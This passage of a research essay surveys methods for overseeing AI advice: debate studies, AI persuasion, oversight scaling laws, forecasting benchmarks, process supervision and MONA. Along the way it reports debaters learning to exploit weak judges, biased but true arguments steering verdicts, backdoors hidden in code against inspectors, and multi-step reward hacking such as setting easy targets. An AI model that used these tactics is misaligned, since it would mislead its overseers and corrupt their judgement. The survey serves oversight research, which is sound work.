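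They also found that later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. One independent critique provided almost all the benefit, so debate on these tasks is hard to distinguish from the critique models that programmers already use. Under the matching argument, researchers would use critique for coding and debate for science, but this experiment doesn't support that division. Rebuttals may matter more where a judge can't run a program to test a criticism.

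### People judging scientific claims

Two studies come closer to the scientific case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge COVID-19 claims, half of them true and half false, without seeing the scientific articles behind them. People who read debates reached 70.1% accuracy. The researchers repeated the study on climate claims, but only with AI judges.

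*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses debates about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn and no hidden text. Judges said which statement they believed before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

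| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who judged alone improved by a statistically significant amount, but their final score was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but these judges were still wrong about 40% of the time.

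Combining votes helped more, but group discussion after the debate added nothing to what people had already gained from reading it. Confident judgements were also more accurate. Across the people who had read debates, alone or before a discussion, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could therefore keep the confident judgements and send only the rest to specialists, whose time is scarce.

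The results for AI judges are harder to interpret. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which they told the models to hold true or false beliefs. When told to hold false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, but it may just have been following its instructions. The mixed results still matter because Irving and colleagues expected developers to save human time by training AI judges to stand in for people in most debates.

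### Whether winning a debate tracks the truth

People can be persuaded of false things, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the human experts had chosen their issues, researched them beforehand and stood to win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

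A change of opinion isn't a measure of accuracy, so these experiments don't show that AI systems win people over to falsehoods more easily than to truths. They show that skill alone can move a verdict. How much that matters in a debate depends on whether both sides have the skill. A simple model makes this clearer. Let t be the advantage that comes from defending the truth, and s the honest side's advantage in persuasive skill, which is negative if the liar is more skilled. The chance that the honest side wins is then

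1 / (1 + e^−(t + s)).

If the debaters are equally skilled and truth alone gives the honest side a 60% chance of winning, then t, the log-odds advantage from truth, is about 0.41. If the dishonest side is skilled enough to win 70% of debates in which truth favors neither side, the honest side's chance falls to 39%. Using two copies of the same model removes most of this imbalance in skill, and short statements limit how much either side can overwhelm the judge with information. But if t is zero, equally skilled debaters each win half the time, so the judge does no better than chance.

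Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured the effect of rhetorical tricks used by only one side of a debate. 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side made its case longer, filled it with jargon, included logical fallacies or exploited first impressions, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. These tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. That is more than the 7.6 points by which Carro's individual judges beat chance, although the two studies used very different material.

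Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first pair may have been easier to solve.

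Judges who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. Perhaps better reasoners pay more attention to such evidence, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to do so makes them more accurate.

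A debater may influence the judge in other ways even if every statement is true and the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that several true arguments may be good enough to win, so the debater can choose among them for another purpose. In the enzyme debate, Alice could pick the winning argument that also makes a particular company's drug look promising. They show mathematically that small biases of this kind, each within the protocol's tolerance, can convey more and more information as the rounds go on. Their partial remedy is to check for errors that repeatedly favor the same direction.

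Training gives debaters a reason to find whatever persuades their judge. Carro and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge has improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and colleagues, with the first evidence that models trained through debate game their rewards less than models trained on standard AI feedback. This suggests that debate with an imperfect judge can still provide a better training signal than standard AI feedback.

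### What happens as the gap widens

Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the systems they oversee, so the size of the gap matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play each other in four games that imitate oversight. They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above its opponent in the same game should win about ten times for every loss.

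They then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The chain fails if any one of these checks fails. When the final system scored 400 points higher in general ability than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding backdoors hidden in code. Both estimates fall as the gap grows.

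Debate's 51.7% success rate represents less real oversight than the code game's 10.0%, even though it is about five times higher. A judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, so 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfection. Random players almost never win the code game, so its 10.0% is further above chance.

The trends behind these figures are more favourable to debate. Stronger judges did better on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, greater strength helped attackers much more than inspectors, mostly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked at all. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The code was simple enough that people could often see the backdoors. Engels and colleagues also prompted models to behave deceptively instead of training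 them to, so the percentages are poor predictions for future systems. The comparison is still some evidence against the idea that people overseeing code lack only time, because the inspectors' ability mattered too.

### When the evidence shares an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly rational judge. Debate breaks a conclusion into a deductive argument and examines one part of it, but scientific conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence, each uncertain, whose errors may have a common cause. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, is one of the paper's authors.

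Their example is ten papers that suggest a new AI system isn't secretly scheming and that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. To apply this to the enzyme, suppose ten papers each conclude that the mutation changes its shape, and a judge initially thinks this is as likely as not. Each paper has a 90% chance of supporting the conclusion if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so each multiplies the odds by three. If the papers were independent, all ten would raise the odds to 3^10, or 59,049 to 1.

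But all ten used the same computer model of the enzyme, and there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes papers support the conclusion 90% of the time whether it is true or not. The chance of ten supporting papers is 0.9^10, about 35%, if the conclusion is true. If it is false, the chance is

0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 7%.

Together, the ten papers therefore raise the odds only to about 5 to 1, and another thousand papers using the same model would not raise them further. If the model is wrong, the ten papers provide no evidence, yet Bob could examine each one without finding a mistake in the work or how it was reported.

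Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2018. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. One debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the considerations combine by addition, but weren't sure about other cases. Independent evidence combines this way if one adds the logarithms of the odds ratios, but this no longer holds when the papers share an assumption.

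A good opponent could sometimes correct the problem. If Bob notices the shared computer model, he can dispute the claim that the papers are independent, and the engineer can look for the model's name in the ten methods sections, which is as easy as checking Alice's quotation. It is harder to judge how likely the model is to be wrong, and that likelihood greatly affects the odds. The engineer cannot check a figure such as 20%, and experts may disagree about it. Bob may also fail to notice the shared model, particularly if he and Alice are copies of one system that learned its biochemistry from papers using it.

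Prover-estimator debate assigns probabilities to smaller claims, but separate probabilities don't show which claims would fail together. The year after it was published, Bowkis and colleagues concluded that existing protocols still didn't handle correlated uncertainty satisfactorily. They suggest testing new protocols on non-experts, using tasks where the evidence is correlated in complicated ways and specialists know the answer.

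They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to examine more closely. A second AI would score these studies by how well it could predict the original conclusions from them. This would leave fewer results to combine, but studies that predict the ten enzyme papers' conclusions well could easily repeat their mistake. One new experiment of the same quality that didn't use the computer model would be more useful, since it would raise the odds from 5:1 to 15:1.

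## Missing outcomes as the limit in strategic advice, and supervision by prediction

Someone who doubts ten papers about an enzyme can pay for one more experiment. The directors of the kitchen-equipment company can only really test the advice to enter Brazil by following it. Even that is a poor test, because the result will come years too late, won't show how the options they rejected would have turned out, and may reflect luck rather than the quality of the advice.

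### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with remarkably good intuitions, while Kahneman had spent much of his on intuitions that go wrong. They agreed that the situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough chances to learn them.

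A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and a commander who has fought many fires has had the chance to learn them. A trader with a hunch about a share may have had just as much practice, but the price already reflects any public clue that could have helped him.

Strategic advice often fails both conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They blame this on large historical developments being too complex to forecast, rather than on the experts. A person can also be an expert in one part of her job and not in another. A consultant who handles Brazilian import licences every month probably knows how long a licence takes, but may have no special insight into Brazil's economy three years from now.

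She can't rely on her own confidence to tell the two apart. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A well-written memo could give its readers the same feeling.

More recent evidence also suggests that knowing a subject isn't enough. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) to discuss risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

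### How many decisions it takes to compare two advisers

Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 55% of the time and another's 60%. To tell them apart, a company needs roughly this many decisions from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference between two equally good advisers at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A company that enters two markets a year on one adviser's recommendation would need 765 years to make 1,530 decisions. If the better adviser succeeded 75% of the time, 85 decisions each would be enough, but they would still take more than forty years. The software company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it accumulated 1,530 in about a week.

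An AI adviser could build a track record faster than a human adviser because thousands of companies might use the same system. But the results would take years to arrive, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the system. If one system favoured Brazil and its competitor favoured Mexico, a single recession in either country could decide which had the better record. Nobody would know how the rejected options would have turned out, so even a clear winner might not have recommended the best ones.

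### Forecasts that someone can score

Outcome prediction partly avoids this problem by breaking the advice into claims that can soon be checked. Suppose the memo on Brazil gives an 80% chance that a suitable local partner will sign by March, a 30% chance that the currency will fall by more than a tenth this year, and a 60% chance that the main rival will open a warehouse in São Paulo by June. The directors can score all three forecasts long before they know whether the venture has paid off.

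The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the partner signs, the currency holds and the rival stays away, the memo scores 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, an average of about 0.16. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If q is the true probability, the expected score is

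(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. Someone who rightly believes that an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

The score also depends on the questions. Anyone who correctly gives 5% to a long list of rare events will average 0.0475 without showing much skill, so Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable.

In Kahneman and Klein's terms, scored forecasts give an adviser the practice she would otherwise lack, but they can't help where the situation contains no reliable clues.

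### Training a model on its scores

A language model can get far more of this practice than any person. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

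The researchers first had to deal with overconfidence. A standard training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. Suppose it samples two forecasts, 95% and 100%, for events that really are 95% likely. The 100% forecast scores slightly higher when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't, so its average reward is lower. But the division makes the small gains count as much as the large losses, and the 100% forecast scores higher 95% of the time, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. The second model sometimes produced gibberish or drifted between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for that.

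They tested the final system on 1,265 later questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
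| The small model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training clearly helped, although the market's forecasts were still much better. In a simulation, the trained model nevertheless made $52 on $433 of bets against the market, almost entirely on questions where the price was between 40% and 60%. The gap between the trained model and o1 was barely statistically significant, so comparing two good forecasters can take over a thousand questions. Comparing two advisers similarly takes over a thousand decisions, but questions are much cheaper and faster to collect.

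*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small model trained on about 2,100 questions, with web searches as part of the training, scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between Turtel's model and o1 was barely detectable with 1,265 questions, so detecting one this small would take tens of thousands. Both scores are also slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The more convincing gains were a 31% fall in calibration error and a cost about 5% of the larger models'.

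The reward used in training affects which forecasting skill improves. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model with five different scoring rules. The copy trained with the Brier score was best at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, while a logarithmic rule produced the best calibration. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) had a model name the outcome instead of judging a given one, which is closer to what an adviser does. The Brier score alone did little to reward right answers to hard questions, because being right barely changes the score when confidence is low. Adding a reward for correct answers helped.

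### Where AI forecasters stand

On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which lower scores are better, the best language model scored 0.101 in October 2025 and superforecasters scored 0.081. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute expected models to catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 it reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

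That was sooner than some forecasters had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the Cup, projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Cup doesn't show that this has happened, because it wasn't a controlled match against those professionals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens tournament wins to exhibition results.

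The claim of parity on ForecastBench is also open to dispute. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in disputing parity, but the objection is sound.

Another weakness is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with those prices in August and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably did better than the price after a correction for the number of comparisons. A system that copied the price would have looked excellent. The directors have no such price, because there is no prediction market on whether their company will succeed in Brazil.

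These results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at short-range questions about public events. Companies, hedge funds and the British government have already used these systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### How a test can flatter a forecaster

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run *backtests*, in which they give a model only information from before a past date and ask it about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways the answers can leak into these tests.

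The choice of questions can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

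Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous later. Models may also know about events after their official cutoff date. Turtel and colleagues took precautions against such leaks, including asking another model to flag headlines that revealed later events, but such filters can miss some.

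Live contests avoid these leaks but can reward gambling. Suppose one election with even odds will decide all hundred questions in a contest. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0 or 1. She averages 0.5, which is twice as bad, but she beats the honest forecaster half the time. With many such gamblers, the top of the table will probably include a lucky one. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of betting. This is likewise weak evidence of skill, because returns like that usually require large risks, and people seldom hear about those who took them and lost.

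Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how much these problems inflated earlier scores.

### Checking forecasts before the event

The directors can still test a forecast for contradictions while they wait. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that the venture will be profitable and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell the system a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins, charging 60 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second. They would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a refined version of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency across ten kinds of logical rule.

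One rule concerns conditional probabilities. If the system gives Brazil a 50% chance of cutting its tariff, and the venture an 80% chance of profit if the tariff is cut, it must give a 40% chance that both happen. Among the forecasters tested, inconsistency on this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The simpler rule about opposites was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

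These correlations arise partly because better models are better at both tasks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. A model could also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. Evaluators therefore have good reason to reject a memo that contradicts itself, but little reason to trust one just because it doesn't, especially if the developer has trained the system to pass the checks. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028, so people can eventually test whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods.

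Another approach is to show evaluators a simulated outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this method, which they call *hindsight simulation*, with a shopping chatbot.

1. A shopper asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. She decides whether to buy one.
3. A model simulates what happens next, such as her discovering that her new television lacks the resolution she wanted.
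4. She rates the chatbot after seeing this result, and training rewards it for a good rating.

During training, a language model played the shopper. The researchers then recruited 200 people to compare the resulting hindsight-trained chatbot with one trained on ratings from before the outcome. People liked the two about equally at first, giving them 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5, respectively. After learning whether their purchases met their needs, they gave the hindsight-trained chatbot 3.71 and the other 2.65. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, 23% regretted their choice, compared with 64% with the other. On a scale where −1 means buying an unsuitable product, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable one, the average result was 0.43 with the hindsight-trained chatbot and −0.16 with the other.

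The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more attractively. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, since the chatbot's answer doesn't influence those mistakes. The method therefore addresses openness to persuasion more than missing outcomes. The simulator could check whether a television had the right resolution, but no simulator can look up whether a company will succeed in Brazil. A simulator that wrongly predicts a boom in the Brazilian economy will reward advice that depends on one. The researchers accept that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term consequences.

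### Why accurate forecasts can still make bad advice

Even if the directors had an AI system that forecast events perfectly well, they would still need *conditional forecasts*, which show how the chance of an outcome depends on their own choices. An example is the chance of a profit if they enter with a partner compared with the chance if they enter alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

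Even an accurate conditional forecast may answer the wrong question. Suppose Brazil's economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the venture has a 70% chance of profit in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one. The directors read the early signs, so they enter 80% of the time when the economy is going to be strong and 20% when it isn't. Among the cases where they enter, the economy is strong 80% of the time, and the chance of profit is

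0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

That correctly answers "If they enter, will they make a profit?" But if the directors took it as a reason to enter regardless of the signs, their chance of a profit would be only 50%. The forecast describes the cases where they choose to enter, while they want to know what entering would cause.

A forecaster can reduce the error by making separate forecasts for strong and weak economies, and for any other circumstances that matter. An AI system can work through a thousand combinations of these circumstances, which no human team would attempt. Nobody has yet measured how well this works. The institute's researchers plan to test it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Some business advice doesn't suffer from missing outcomes, because a business can run a similar experiment.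 An online shop, for example, can show different prices to different customers at random. The company deciding whether to enter Brazil can't do this, because it can't repeat the decision hundreds of times.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. Advice can work the same way. If the memo gives the venture a 90% chance of success, the directors build a proper distribution network, and it succeeds 90% of the time. If the memo says 5%, they send one salesman, and it succeeds 5% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0475, and lower is better. Training on the scores would therefore favour the pessimistic memo,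 although the company would be much better off with the optimistic one.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts as a solution. The adviser would state the chance of success for each possible budget, so the directors' choice of budget would no longer make the forecast true or false. But the directors can score only the forecast for the budget they choose. An adviser could be right about every budget they adopt and wrong about all the others, and they would have no outcomes that showed her errors.

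Advice also requires values. Suppose success in Brazil would earn $10 million and failure would cost $4 million. Entering makes money on average if the chance of success is above 4/14, or about 29%. At 40%, a company with large reserves might reasonably enter, while a family firm that would go bankrupt after losing $4 million might reasonably refuse, and neither would be making a forecasting mistake.

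The Brier score ignores such stakes. If the true chance is 60% and the adviser says 45%, her expected score worsens by 0.0225, but a board that cares only about average profit will enter either way. If the true chance is 35% and she says 25%, her expected score worsens by only 0.01, yet the same board will stay out and give up an expected $0.9 million. Research on forecasting rarely measures how forecast errors affect decisions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines model forecasts with those from other sources, states that its improvements are in accuracy rather than the quality of decisions.

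An adviser also decides which forecasts to make. The memo could be accurate about the partner, the currency and the warehouse but never mention that a new safety rule might ban the company's best-selling oven. Scoring the memo's forecasts would not reveal this omission.

### From ninety days to three years

Most evidence about AI forecasters comes from short-term forecasts. The comparison of five scoring rules used events 7 to 90 days ahead, while the directors need to look about three years ahead. Good Judgment pointed out in March, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, that the benchmark's settled questions were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

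Some human forecasting skill does carry over to longer forecasts. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is encouraging for forecasts of about a year, but it doesn't show that skill lasts for three years or ten. Tetlock's results for distant political events suggest that it may fade almost completely.

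Training makes this harder. If a model learns who won an election and is then trained to predict the earlier primaries, the election result reveals the answer. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches a question about July, it has learned what happened in June. As Paleka and colleagues point out, this trains only short-range forecasting. Training on three-year forecasts without such hints would require questions from at least three years ago, and the model may already have been trained on text that reveals the answers.

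Forecasts of AI progress show how a successful method can fail over longer periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, which may work badly when a field is changing quickly. Some experts attribute the underestimates to a single run of bad luck, because most AI capabilities advance together and a forecaster who is wrong about one is wrong about many. Either way, anyone who wants strategic advice about AI should be cautious about systems whose records come from predicting elections and share prices.

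A forecast may also be impossible to score, even after its target date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster how likely Americans were to have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It answered 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and the United States doesn't routinely count colds. Without that count, nobody may be able to tell even in 2040 whether infections have halved, but a reader can check today whether the forecaster's reasons are true.

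## Process supervision for plans whose results cannot be awaited

The directors can likewise judge the Brazil memo's reasons now, without waiting three years for its results. Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements like these, made about each step of its reasoning.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made the general case for process supervision. They worked at Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, and credited most of the idea to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Their first argument is a practical one. Collecting results for long-range questions, such as those about policy, is expensive or even impossible, but people can often judge a short piece of work straight away. Developers can therefore get immediate feedback on a long task if they can split it into short ones that each make sense alone.

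Their second argument is about safety. If a developer trains an adviser on the venture's first-year profit, the adviser might learn to favour partners who pay a large sum up front and claim it back later, and the directors might never work out why it favours them. If the developer rewards only sound steps, the adviser gets no reward for raising the profit figure and so has no reason to learn hidden ways of doing so, though it can still gain by making a bad step look good.

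Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to train systems on final results instead. A developer can almost always improve a system's score by training all its parts together this way, but the parts then stop doing separate jobs that a person can check. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

### Step labels in mathematics

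Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics, where they could check both the answers and the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on school word problems. Some versions learned from final answers alone, and others imitated human-written worked solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

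| Model learned from | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

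Final accuracy was similar under both kinds of supervision, but models trained only on answers made reasoning errors more often. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. Its first figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if only one had to.

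The following year, step labels also produced better answers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Its reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and picked the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. The solutions it picked were correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 recent exam and competition questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

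Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on identical sets, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. The model trained on step labels again did better. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so marking the first wrong step gives much more information than marking the whole attempt wrong. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two methods because Uesato's team had collected far fewer step labels.

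Neither experiment tested judgement without known results. Lightman's labellers saw the correct final answer, and Uesato's saw a complete reference solution. The directors have neither for Brazil. Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models only on choosing between finished solutions, and didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Step-level reward models since then

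Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon automated them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods for doing this, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. The basic technique is to have a model complete a solution many times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. The resulting reward model scores steps but is trained on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore distinguishes the kind of reward model from the kind of supervision.

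Researchers now also train many reasoning models on final answers that a program can check. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such rewards are hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, whereas a step-level reward model can be biased, and a system can learn to exploit it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can also encourage needlessly long reasoning. Researchers still use step feedback, though. *AudioRSI* (2026), published this October, has a model supervise its own reasoning steps on questions about sound, because rewarding only the answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as careful analysis.

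The results in mathematics may not carry over to strategy. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes next, but choosing a local partner is a good step only if the rest of the plan suits that partner. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an AI agent's single actions are not clearly right or wrong, and that researchers have to estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes. The directors do not have those outcomes.

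Uesato and colleagues also point out that bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers teaches fairly sound reasoning too. In other domains, they note, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction. Process supervision could therefore matter more in strategy than in mathematics, even though good step labels are harder to get for strategy.

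### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training algorithm called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a combination of steps that its designers wouldn't want.

1. The system takes one action.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
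3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and uses the total to make that action more or less likely in future.
4. The system takes its next action, and nothing that happens from then on changes the reward for the first.

Ordinary reinforcement learning instead favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with the overseer's approval.

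Suppose an AI system first sets sales targets for the Brazilian venture and then writes a plan that someone scores against those targets. The overseer doesn't notice that one set of targets is too easy, so she rewards either set with 0.8. The later plan scores 0.5 against demanding targets and 1.0 against easy ones. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training gives demanding targets a total of 1.3 and easy ones 1.8, so the system learns to set easy targets. Under MONA both choices get 0.8, so the system has no incentive to prefer the easy ones, and the overseer doesn't have to understand the trick for this to work. David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, stressed this advantage in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025).

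### What the experiments found

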